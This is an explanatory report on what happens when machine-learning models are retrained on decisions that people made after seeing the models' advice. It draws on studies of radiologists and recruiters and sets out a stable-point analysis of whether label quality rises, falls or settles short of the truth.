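# Feedback loops between machine-learning models and the people they advise: when retraining on assisted decisions converges, and when it settles short of the truth

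## What is the feedback loop between a model and the people it advises?

A feedback loop arises when an organisation trains a machine-learning model on people's decisions, shows those people the model's recommendations, and then trains the next version on what they decided. Such models advise doctors on diagnoses, recruiters on job applicants and moderators on social-media posts. Each new version depends partly on human judgement and partly on the previous version's advice. Over many versions, the decisions can move towards the right answers or away from them.

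Economists worried as early as the 1920s about a closely related problem, forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. Machine-learning researchers began studying it in 2020. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) say they are the first to analyse the case in which a person makes decisions with a model's advice and the model is then retrained on those decisions. The example below elaborates on theirs.

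### One full cycle

A healthcare company wants software that proposes a diagnosis from the notes of a patient's visit. The *ground truth* is the correct answer to the case, which is the disease, if any, that the patient had at the time of the visit, even if nobody ever finds out. The company does not have the ground truth, only the diagnoses that doctors wrote down. Each of these is a *label*, a recorded human decision that the company trains its model to reproduce, right or wrong. The first labels come from doctors working without the software, so they record *unassisted decisions*.

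The company trains a first model on the old diagnoses and installs it. A doctor who examines a patient with a cough and a fever now sees bronchitis suggested on her screen. She may have thought of bronchitis anyway, she may change her mind from pneumonia, or she may overrule the suggestion. Whatever she enters is an *assisted decision*, meaning one made after seeing the model's recommendation, and it goes into the same file as the old diagnoses. After some months the company trains a second model on the new entries and installs that one. A *retraining round* is one cycle of deploying a model, collecting the assisted decisions and training the next model on them.

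In symbols, let *x* stand for what the notes contain about a patient and *y\** for the disease the patient really has. In round *t* the model *M<sub>t</sub>* outputs a suggestion *M<sub>t</sub>(x)*. The doctor looks at the patient and the suggestion and records

*h<sub>t</sub> = H(x, M<sub>t</sub>(x))*.

The company then picks the next model, *M<sub>t+1</sub>*, so that its outputs differ as little as possible from the recorded *h<sub>t</sub>*. The true disease *y\** appears nowhere in this procedure. It can enter only through the doctor, to the extent that her examination leads her to it. (In this simple version each model sees only the previous round's labels. Sühr and colleagues note that the setting extends to companies that keep the older ones.)

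Sühr and colleagues say the process has reached a *stable point* when further rounds no longer change quality, meaning the average closeness of the assisted decisions to the ground truth. In the wider literature, the term usually means that retraining no longer changes the model. Quality can stay constant while the model keeps changing, if every round fixes some errors and adds as many new ones. Here "stable point" means constant quality unless otherwise stated.

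### Why the company uses labels at all

For most patients, confirming a diagnosis is expensive, slow, or both. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent eleven months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers assessed five diagnostic tools. One tool checked mammograms for breast cancer. A biopsy or a long follow-up can confirm whether a patient has cancer, but doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose images already look suspicious, so confirmed results arrive slowly and come from an unrepresentative sample. Another tool estimated the age of a child's skeleton from an x-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by matching the x-ray to pictures in a medical atlas. Different hospitals use different atlases, and further testing does little to resolve disagreements.

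Endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, is an extreme example of how hard a true label can be to obtain, because doctors have historically confirmed it by surgery. *The problem with the 'truth'* points out that a developer who wants to train a model on scans would reasonably have an expert radiologist label them instead, and that the model may then replicate that one expert's opinion in every case. Even expert labels are scarce. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) contrasts computing time, which a developer can buy as needed, with clinicians' limited hours.

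So the company settles for what doctors write down during routine work. These labels are often good. In an eye-clinic study, *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, clinicians' decisions about a disease of the retina were 93.2% accurate when checked against two senior graders who had the full records. But the clinicians' sensitivity was 86.2%, so they missed about one in seven of the cases that the senior graders called positive. A model trained to copy these decisions would copy the misses too.

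The field's terminology makes this easy to miss. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) observe that "ground truth" ordinarily means information that objective evidence shows to be true, but AI developers use it to mean their training data. In the diagnosis example, the developers' usage would make every doctor's mistake true by definition. This report uses the term in its ordinary sense.

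### What agreement with the doctors measures

The company usually tests the model by setting aside some recorded diagnoses and counting how often the model's output matches them. A high score shows that the model reproduces the doctors' diagnoses well. How well it diagnoses patients then depends on how often the doctors were right, which the score doesn't measure.

Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, worked through the difference for a dental disease, an inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root. Write *D* for the disease, *H* for the human reading of the x-ray and *M* for the model's output, with 1 for "present". Studies that take human readings as the reference report P(*M* = 1 | *H* = 1), the chance that the model marks a lesion which the reader marked. Their titles and abstracts promise P(*M* = 1 | *D* =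 1), the chance that it marks a lesion which is there. When researchers examined the tissue of dissected jaws, readers of a single digital x-ray had found only 27% of the real lesions. Suppose a model agrees with the readers on 90% of what they marked, also marks 2% of what they left blank, and otherwise behaves as they do. Its sensitivity to the disease itself is then

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26.

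Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario rather than a correction, because a model might also detect some lesions that its readers miss, and a study with only the readers' labels cannot show whether it does. Of the 44 studies they identified, 34 used either a reading of the same image as their reference or a reference that could not be reconstructed from the text. One commercial product family scored 92.3% in a small evaluation against readers of the same x-rays and 47.9% in a larger one against independent three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in their patients and design, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the choice of reference.

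All five tools in the hospital study had come with high accuracy figures, and all five disappointed the managers in local pilots. But the managers mostly compared the tools with the judgement of their own radiologists. The pilots therefore showed that agreement with one group of experts did not carry over to another, which doesn't prove that the tools were wrong about the patients. Lebovitz and colleagues also studied "frozen" tools, which regulations at the time barred from learning during use, so their findings concern a single pass from labels to model and not the feedback loop.

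The test is even weaker inside the loop, because the doctors have seen the model's suggestions before they produce the labels. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on an evaluation of software for reading animal x-rays, objects to a clear case of this circularity. The evaluators took the majority opinion as the correct answer and counted the software's output among the opinions, so the output was graded against an answer it had helped determine. The same thing happens less visibly when a doctor accepts a suggestion because it is on the screen. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no sign of this in the methods of their 44 studies, where the model and the reader were only using the same image, but the diagnosis company has both problems.

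### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The general theory behind the loop concerns predictions that influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that invalidated it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after publication. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning by letting the data distribution depend on which model is in use, whereas ordinary theory assumes it is fixed. They called prediction under this condition *performative* and worked out when repeated retraining settles.

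*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a model forecasts that a patient will very probably die. The doctors conclude from this that treatment is futile and withdraw it, and the patient dies, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. In the other, a second model forecasts that a patient will be readmitted within weeks of discharge. The staff arrange extra follow-up care and the patient stays at home, so this forecast is self-negating.

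In both cases the world itself has changed. A patient who might have lived is dead, and the record of the death is correct. In the diagnosis loop, only the record changes. If the model suggests bronchitis for a patient with pneumonia, she still has pneumonia, even if the doctor enters bronchitis in her file. Sühr and colleagues make this their main departure from the earlier theory. The ground truth stays constant, while the quality of the human labels that stand in for it changes.

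What accuracy shows depends on whether the model's advice changes the outcome itself or only the recorded label. When the outcome changes, *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a potentially paradoxical goal, since a forecaster can be accurate by bringing about what the forecast predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which predictions exactly match the outcomes they induce yet explain none of the variation between cases. Those predictions do at least match something that happened. If only the label changes, a model can match the records perfectly because they contain its own mistakes, approved by a doctor. But the same patients have the same diseases under any model, so it makes sense to ask whether the tenth round is better than the first, even if nobody has the means to answer.

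The separation is less clear in a clinic than in theory. A wrong diagnosis leads to wrong treatment, which changes the course of the disease, so the fixed fact is the patient's condition at the visit, not her later health. Some tasks, such as judging the age of a skeleton against different atlases, may not have a single correct answer for the labels to approach.

### Drift, and models trained on their own output

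Recorded diagnoses also change for reasons unrelated to any software, such as an ageing population, a new virus or a better laboratory test. Engineers call such changes drift, and their standard remedy is to retrain the model. Fybish and Susnjak separate external shifts like ageing from internal ones, which the deployed model causes. An ageing population changes which patients a doctor sees. The feedback loop can leave the patients and the chance that their symptoms mean pneumonia unchanged, and alter only the chance that a doctor records pneumonia for those symptoms. Retraining helps a model catch up with an ageing population, but in the feedback loop it is one of the steps that produce the change.

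An operator usually faces both the model's influence and changes in the surroundings at once, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that, for a simple class of models, an observer can calculate the strength of a model's influence from three successive versions, provided that nothing else changes. If the surroundings also change from round to round, the calculation requires further assumptions about how they change.

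The other related case is training on a model's own output with no person in between. Developers of language models have mostly discussed this as *model collapse*, in which text from one model enters the training data of the next, and after several generations the output can lose much of its variety or otherwise degenerate. Hardt cites work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised such loops. In the diagnosis loop, each case is a new patient, and the doctor who examines the patient can see things that the notes leave out. She may correct the model, but she may also overrule a correct suggestion and introduce an error that no earlier version contained, so her involvement does not by itself guarantee an improvement.

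The distinction between the two loops depends on how people respond to the model's suggestions. If doctors accepted every suggestion, the labels would simply be the model's output. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) lists training on synthetic data alongside annotators who delegate labelling to an AI system and annotators whose judgement is influenced by using one. *Scalable Stewardship* reports a related effect in medical benchmarks, where developers treated labels produced by a language model as settled, and those labels biased the models trained against them. The paper's physician-made reference set had only 50 cases, enough to detect large effects but not small ones.

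### Three courses, one set of records

The quality of the diagnoses can rise, fall or stay the same from one round to the next. The company can see little of this, as an invented example shows. Three hospitals start with models that are right in 80 of every 100 cases, and the doctors at each hospital change 4 of every 100 suggestions. In this example, each new model reproduces the last round's labels exactly, and the mix of patients stays the same.

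| | What the doctors' 4 changes do | Right labels per 100, rounds 1 to 3 | Agreement between doctors and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | correct 4 errors | 84, 88, 92 | 96% in every round |
| Hospital B | spoil 4 right answers | 76, 72, 68 | 96% in every round |
| Hospital C | correct 2 errors, spoil 2 right answers | 80, 80, 80 | 96% in every round |

Each company has the notes, the suggestions and the recorded diagnoses. An entry shows that a doctor changed "bronchitis" to "pneumonia", but not whether the change was a correction or a mistake. Hospital C's quality has reached a stable point, although its labels still change, and its agreement rate is the same as at the hospital that improves and the one that declines.

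It also doesn't help much if the doctors eventually stop changing the model's answers. Agreement then reaches 100%, and the company can conclude that its model has settled, but agreement would be 100% whether the model was right 95 times in a hundred or 65. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a settled model produces contain no evidence against it, even if a better model exists. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the company in their example can distinguish a downward spiral from steady improvement only by trying to measure the ground truth itself, at whatever cost.

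## How does a recommendation change the decision a person records?

The labels at Hospitals A, B and C diverged because their doctors responded differently to the same kind of suggestion. A recommendation can affect a recorded diagnosis in three ways. The doctor may move her answer towards it (*adoption*). She may put less *effort* into her own examination because she expects the model to be right. Over time, her own judgement may change, so that she would record something different even with the software switched off (*carry-over*).

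### Adoption and the weight on advice

Adoption is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. Suppose a radiologist judges from an x-ray of the hand that a child's skeleton is 10 years old. The software then suggests 12, and she records 10.5. Her *weight on advice*, *w*, is the share of the distance from her own estimate to the recommendation that she moved:

*w* = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (10.5 − 10) / (12 − 10) = 0.25.

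A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the software's recommendation, and a weight of 1 means that she copied it. Calculating the weight requires her initial estimate, which routine records seldom contain, and the weight is undefined when that estimate already matches the recommendation. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often people switch to the recommendation after first disagreeing with it.

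The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. Say the radiologist's errors have a standard deviation of 2 years and the software's 1 year, that neither errs more often in one direction, and that the two sets of errors are unrelated. The mean squared error of the recorded ages is then

(1 − *w*)² × 2² + *w*² × 1².

The mean squared error is lowest at *w* = 0.8, where it equals 0.8. A radiologist over-relies on the software if she moves further than that and under-uses it if she moves less. At *w* = 0.25 the mean squared error is 2.3, compared with 4 for the radiologist alone and 1 for the software. Her recorded ages are more accurate than the software's output only if she moves more than 60% of the way towards it. A cautious user of good advice can therefore improve her own work and still produce labels that are less accurate than the model's output. If her errors and the software's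 have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both make mistakes on the same blurred images, no weight gives a lower error than copying the software.

With yes-or-no decisions, over-reliance leaves the model's own errors in the labels, while under-use adds new ones. (Participants in Sühr and colleagues' experiment also passed over recommendations that were better than their own answers.)

The way software displays its output also affects people's decisions. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing the confidence score on the screen altered people's judgements. In another experiment it cites, people did better when they learned that the model had passed a case to them but did not see its prediction. A measurement of how much weight people give a recommendation may therefore not hold if the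 display changes.

### Radiologists with a model better than most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest x-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital. The radiologists saw the x-ray alone, with a model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and uses only the image. For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. One group of 33 read the same sixty patients' x-rays in all four settings, with readings of the same patient at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read fifty patients' x-rays first without the predictions and then with them. In both groups, the researchers could compare the same person's assisted and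 unassisted judgements of the same image.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that average, which may differ from the patient's true condition.

By that standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the model's by 18.3%, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. The clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average distance from the expert standard by 4.0%. Offering a random subset of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results.

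The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Predictions helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the model was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist was uncertain and did harm when the radiologist was already confident that the patient did not have the condition.

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. They worked in odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

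log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence in the prediction) + *d* × log(own odds).

Someone who combined everything correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. For example, a radiologist who starts at odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) and receives a prediction that should multiply those odds by 8 should end at 2 to 1 (67%). With the estimated weights, she ends at about 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*: people give the model's evidence too little weight relative to their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect.

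Automation neglect cannot by itself explain why some predictions did harm. A radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up more accurate than before. The harm came from a second error. Radiologists treated the prediction as new information, even though it was based on the same x-ray they had read. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition and the model gives this patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that prediction is evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has already raised her estimate because of the same faint shadow the model detected, the 30% might even be a reason to lower her estimate.

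The radiologists behaved as though there were no overlap. When the model's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues then identified the cases in which ignoring the overlap should move their probabilities in the wrong direction. In those cases, the predictions increased the average distance from the expert standard by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In cases where ignoring the overlap should do no harm, they reduced it by 0.095.

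If a company retrained on assisted readings, the new labels would on average be worse than the model's own output, because the typical radiologist was less accurate than the model and did not become more accurate with its help. Training might remove some of this error, since a model that learns from many radiologists can average out slips that differ from person to person. It could not average out the raised probabilities for unclear images, because the radiologists tended to make that error in the same direction, so the next model would learn to give such images higher probabilities. This is an inference from a single round, since Agarwal and colleagues did not retrain anything.

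The radiologists' unassisted readings contained useful information that the model lacked. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of ill and healthy patients, the model scored 0.85, while a statistical formula that combined its predictions with those readings scored 0.88. The radiologists lost that information when they combined the model's predictions with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the radiologist or the model should decide most cases alone.

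### Checking less when the model is usually right

In the radiology experiment, radiologists took 4% longer when they had the predictions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua proposes that people will nevertheless check less as a model improves, and that a better model can therefore lead to worse decisions.

In Dell'Acqua's argument, a recruiter can follow the model's assessment of a candidate or make the effort to check and find out for certain. If that effort offsets a tenth of the value of a right decision, she should check only when her chance of being wrong otherwise exceeds 10%. She gets every decision right with a useless model, because she is unsure about every candidate and checks them all, and with a perfect model, because she can follow it without checking. With a model in between, she doesn't check the candidates for whom the model seems reliable, and she gets some of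 them wrong. Accuracy therefore falls as the model improves from useless to fairly good, and then rises again. Her perfect accuracy with a useless model depends on his simplifying assumption that checking always reveals the truth, but he argues that accuracy still dips without it.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applicants for a software job and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested respondents' numeracy, so he had something close to the ground truth, which is unusual in this field. Recruiters worked either with no model or with one of three models that were right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and the instructions stated the model's accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, and recruiters saw the right answer after each. The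 results cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Recommendations | Model alone, right | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' decisions, right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker model | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Better model | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect model | almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

(The figures for the assisted recruiters are regression estimates that adjust for their characteristics.)

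The main finding is that recruiters did better with the weaker model than with the better one. The difference in accuracy is one percentage point and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference is larger on a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, but it is only borderline significant (*p* of about 0.05).

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker model spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group. But those with the better model did not spend significantly less time than those with no model, nor did they open a significantly different number of items in each application. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people work harder with a model they believe to be mediocre, but less evidence that they put in less effort with a good one.

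Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the *p*-value only just reaches the usual threshold and the two models were described in nearly the same words, one as performing "very well" and the other "well". He thinks the results on time are more likely to replicate. Collins also compares each model's accuracy alone with that of the recruiters who used it, which is the comparison that matters most for retraining. The better model was right 85% of the time and its recruiters 74%, so they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. With the weaker model, the recruiters' changes made no net difference to accuracy.

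The follow rates allow a rough count of how often the recruiters' changes helped or hurt. Of every 100 recommendations from the better model, 85 were right, and the recruiters rejected 26. Since they ended up with 74 right decisions, they must have corrected about 8 errors and overturned about 18 right answers. The same calculation for the weaker model implies that the recruiters caught 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time without help. The reported follow rate for that group may therefore measure something stricter than agreement on whether to interview.

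If a firm trained its next model on these decisions, the labels from recruiters with the better model would be eleven points worse than the model's own output. Too little checking could not have caused this on its own, because recruiters who had stopped checking would have accepted every recommendation and the labels would have stayed at 85%. When people stop checking, the model's errors pass unchanged into the next round. The additional errors came from recruiters who wrongly overruled the model. The more experienced recruiters did worse than the others with the better and near-perfect models.

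Both experiments were short. A doctor who has used a reliable system for a year may check its recommendations much less than a recruiter does on her fortieth application. How carefully people check may also depend on how much work a correction takes, which Beck and colleagues varied in an experiment with annotators.

### Carry-over into unassisted judgement

A doctor who has seen software suggest "bronchitis" for hundreds of coughs may begin to think of bronchitis first, even when not using the software. Glickman and Sharot have measured this kind of change in experiments.

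Carry-over can change the labels even when the weight on advice stays the same. Suppose that after a year with the software, the radiologist's first estimate for the same x-ray has moved from 10 to 11. The software still suggests 12, and she now records 11.25. Her weight is still (11.25 − 11) / (12 − 11) = 0.25, but the label has moved from 10.5 to 11.25. Switching the software off would not bring back the old labels, because her unassisted estimate is now 11.

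The radiology experiment offers some evidence against strong carry-over in the short term. Agarwal and colleagues randomised the order of the four settings, so some radiologists read x-rays without the model after working with it. The order had no detectable effect on the quality of their readings. Their estimates for a patient also did not move towards a prediction they had seen for that patient at least two weeks earlier. But they had read at most a few hundred x-rays, far fewer than a radiologist reads in a year. Dell'Acqua's recruiters never worked without their model after the practice round, so his results cannot show whether their own judgement had changed.

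The way people respond to recommendations does change over longer periods. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

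The radiologists may have learned that the software was reliable, stopped checking its findings, or begun to interpret scans the way it does. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too coarse a measure to distinguish between these explanations. A model trained on the second year's reports would be given 88% of the software's positive findings labeled as confirmed clots, up from 70% at the start. The labels improved if the software was right about the additional findings, but otherwise they now contain more of its false alarms.

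### The pair, the model, and the better of the two

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task and the model. The broadest summary, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with a model against whichever was better alone, the people or the model. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than either alone when the people were better than the model, but worse than the model alone when the model was better. Showing the model's confidence or an explanation of its output did not make the combination better than both. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the work was done, combinations were more promising in tasks that involve creating content.

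The effect of retraining on assisted decisions depends on whether the person and model together are more accurate than the model alone, because the next model is trained on their decisions in place of the current model's output. The average loss in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that retraining must make a model worse. Suppose doctors are right 90% of the time alone, the model 70%, and the doctors with the model 80%. The meta-analysis would count this as a loss of ten points, because the doctors did better without help. But the labels are ten points more accurate than the model, so the next model can improve. If instead the doctors are right 70% of the time alone and the model 90%, with the pair still at 80%, the meta-analysis would again show a loss of ten points, but the labels would be ten points less accurate than the model.

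The separate results are therefore more useful here than the overall average. Where people were better than the model, the combination tended to beat both, so the labels would have been better than the model's predictions. Where the model was better, the combination tended to do worse than the model alone, as happened with the radiologists and with the recruiters who had the better model. If one group of people followed this pattern as their model improved, retraining would raise the quality of the labels while the model was worse than they were, and lower it once the model was better. But no experiment in the meta-analysis followed one group as its model improved. The pattern comes from comparing different people on different tasks, nearly always in a single session.

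Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the model. The typical participant made 30 decisions without ever finding out which were right. Of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, which Berger and colleagues re-analysed, only 10 gave *outcome feedback*, meaning the right answer after a decision. With feedback, person and model together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below without it. Both estimates are compatible with zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative. The difference was larger where participants also saw explanations of the model's output, at 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without.

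This comparison cannot show that feedback caused the better results. None of the ten papers compared participants who received feedback with participants who didn't on the same task, so the comparison is between different experiments. Researchers can provide feedback only on tasks with clear answers, and people may work better with models on such tasks for other reasons. In addition, at least 36 of the 98 results with feedback come from a single paper by Bansal and colleagues, on classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions.

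Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while adjusting for other features of the experiments, one at a time, and the difference stayed in the same direction. Any one of those features is therefore less likely to explain it, but a combination of them, or something nobody recorded, still could. In three datasets with results for each decision, participants did learn to follow a more accurate model over time, provided they had useful cues about when to trust it. Berger and colleagues call their findings correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

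Even if feedback works, the diagnosis company would struggle to provide it without the patients' true diagnoses. Its doctors' situation is closer to that of participants in the experiments without feedback. If the software also displays explanations, their situation is closer to that of the group with the worst results.

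## How does the quality of one model determine the quality of the next?

The next model learns from the assisted decisions, so its quality depends on how well people do with the current one. The studies of radiologists and recruiters measured this for a handful of models, but following the loop over many rounds requires knowing it for every level of quality the model might reach. Sühr and colleagues express this relationship as a single curve, whose shape determines whether quality rises, falls or settles.

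### The curve and the 45-degree line

Sühr and colleagues call the quality of a decision its *utility* and require three things of it. Utility has a lowest and a highest value, and the correct answer gets the highest. An answer that is clearly closer to the truth scores higher. Two answers score the same if their distances from the truth differ by less than *ε*, an amount too small for the company to care about. Taken literally, the last requirement works only when distances come in steps. On a continuous scale, a chain of such small differences could connect a perfect answer to a terrible one, and every answer in the chain would have to score the same. For diagnoses, the simplest measure is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Average quality is then the number of right diagnoses per 100 patients, the scale used below.

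Let *u* be the quality of a model. The *collaborative characteristic function*, *F*, gives the average quality of the decisions people make when they see the recommendations of a model of quality *u*. The *human gain*, *F*(*u*) − *u*, is the amount by which people improve on the model, and it is negative if they make worse decisions than the model. At Hospital A, where the doctors corrected four errors, *F*(80) was 84. *F*(80) was 76 at Hospital B and 80 at Hospital C.

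Under *perfect learning*, each new model reproduces the previous round's labels exactly, so it has the same quality as those labels:

*u*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *F*(*u*<sub>*t*</sub>).

If the first model has quality *s*, the assisted decisions have quality *F*(*s*) in the first round, *F*(*F*(*s*)) in the second, and so on. Sühr and colleagues call this sequence the *collaborative learning path*. It reaches a stable point at a quality *u* where *F*(*u*) = *u*, because people then neither raise nor lower the model's average quality.

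The path can be drawn on a graph with the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of the assisted decisions on the vertical axis, both on the same scale. The graph shows the curve *F* and the 45-degree line on which the two qualities are equal. The path starts on the horizontal axis at the first model's quality and goes straight up to the curve, where the height is the quality of the first round's labels. The second model has that same quality, so the path moves sideways to the 45-degree line, which converts the height into a position on the horizontal axis. It then goes up or down to the curve again, and the steps repeat. The path climbs to the right like a staircase where the curve lies above the line, and goes back to the left where the curve lies below it. Every stable point lies where the curve meets the line.

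### Curves that stay on one side of the line

Sühr and colleagues prove two propositions about this process. The first, *collaborative improvement*, applies when the curve is nowhere below the line, meaning that people never make a model's output worse on average. Quality then never falls from one round to the next, and after enough rounds it stays constant. The second, *collaborative harm*, applies when the curve is nowhere above the line. Quality then never rises, and it also eventually stays constant.

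Quality cannot fall from one round to the next if each model learns perfectly from its labels and people never do worse than the model advising them. If one round's labels have quality 82, the next model also has quality 82, and the people it advises produce labels of quality at least 82.

Average quality also cannot rise forever, because it has a maximum. If the maximum is 100 and every change is at least one point, a path that starts at 70 can rise at most 30 times, and quality is constant after the last rise. The same argument, with falls instead of rises and a minimum instead of a maximum, proves the proposition about harm.

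If doctors corrected half of the remaining errors in every round, quality would go from 80 to 90, 95 and 97.5, and would approach 100 without ever reaching it. This can't happen if every change in quality has to be at least a certain size, but that minimum may be very small when quality is an average over many patients. With 10,000 patients a round, one corrected diagnosis changes the average by a hundredth of a point, so quality could rise 3,000 times on its way from 70 to 100. At one round a month, that would take 250 years. The company could declare the process settled whenever a round changes quality by less than a point, but changes of half a point a round add up to ten points over twenty rounds.

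Even if quality never falls from one model to the next, it can settle short of the truth. Sühr and colleagues' proposition claims only that quality settles, and their proof of that is sound. But the full proof ends by concluding that the path reaches maximum utility, which doesn't follow. Doctors who accept every suggestion satisfy the condition for collaborative improvement, since their labels are exactly as good as the model, so a model that is right 70% of the time stays at 70% however often it is retrained. Perfect quality is always a stable point under this condition, because people who never do worse than the model can't make a perfect one worse. There may also be lower stable points, and quality stops improving if it reaches one.

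The condition is also hard to guarantee in advance. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules for combining the probabilities given by several people or models into one yes-or-no answer. If such a rule is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible setting, it must in effect always follow the same party. This applies to a doctor who wants a rule that never does worse than the model, because such a rule would also never do worse than the less accurate of the two. Always following her own judgement would fail wherever she was less accurate than the model, so she could only copy it. Her curve would then be the 45-degree line, and each model would be no better than the last.

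Real doctors work in one setting and have more information about the patient than two probabilities, so they may well improve on a particular model. Whether they would improve on models of every quality has to be measured in their clinic. The pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis would give a curve that starts above the line and ends below it, a case that neither proposition covers.

### Three stable points and the choice of first model

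If the curve is continuous, it must meet the line somewhere. At the bottom of the scale it cannot be below the line, and at the top it cannot be above, so an unbroken curve has to touch or cross the line at least once. It may do so several times. Take an invented hospital with this curve:

| Quality of the model, *u* | Quality of the assisted decisions, *F*(*u*) |
|---|---|
| up to 70 | 30 + *u*/2 |
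| 70 to 80 | 2*u* − 75 |
| 80 and above | 45 + *u*/2 |

The curve crosses the line at 60, 75 and 90. Doctors improve on models below 60 and on models between 75 and 90. They spoil the output of models between 60 and 75, perhaps because the errors have become plausible enough to mislead them, and of models above 90. Here is what happens to four different first models:

| First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Settles at |
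|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 60 |
| 74 | 73 | 71 | 67 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 60 |
| 76 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 90 |
| 99 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 90 |

The stable points at 60 and 90 are *attracting*. Near them the curve is flatter than the line, so each round halves the remaining distance. Near 75 the curve is steeper than the line, so each round doubles the distance from 75. A model at exactly 75 stays there, but the smallest disturbance sends it away. Every first model below 75 leads to 60, and every first model above 75 leads to 90.

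Spending on a better first model therefore has very uneven returns. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 74%, or from 76% to 99%, makes no difference in the long run, but raising it from 74% to 76% eventually adds 30 correct diagnoses per 100 patients. The company cannot locate the dividing line without the ground truth. The decline is also hard to notice early, because accuracy that starts at 74% falls by only one point in the first round.

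A company that trains its first model on unassisted decisions has little choice over the starting point, because under perfect learning that model is exactly as accurate as the doctors were without software. If they were right 74 times in 100, this hospital's diagnoses end up 14 percentage points less accurate than before it bought the software.

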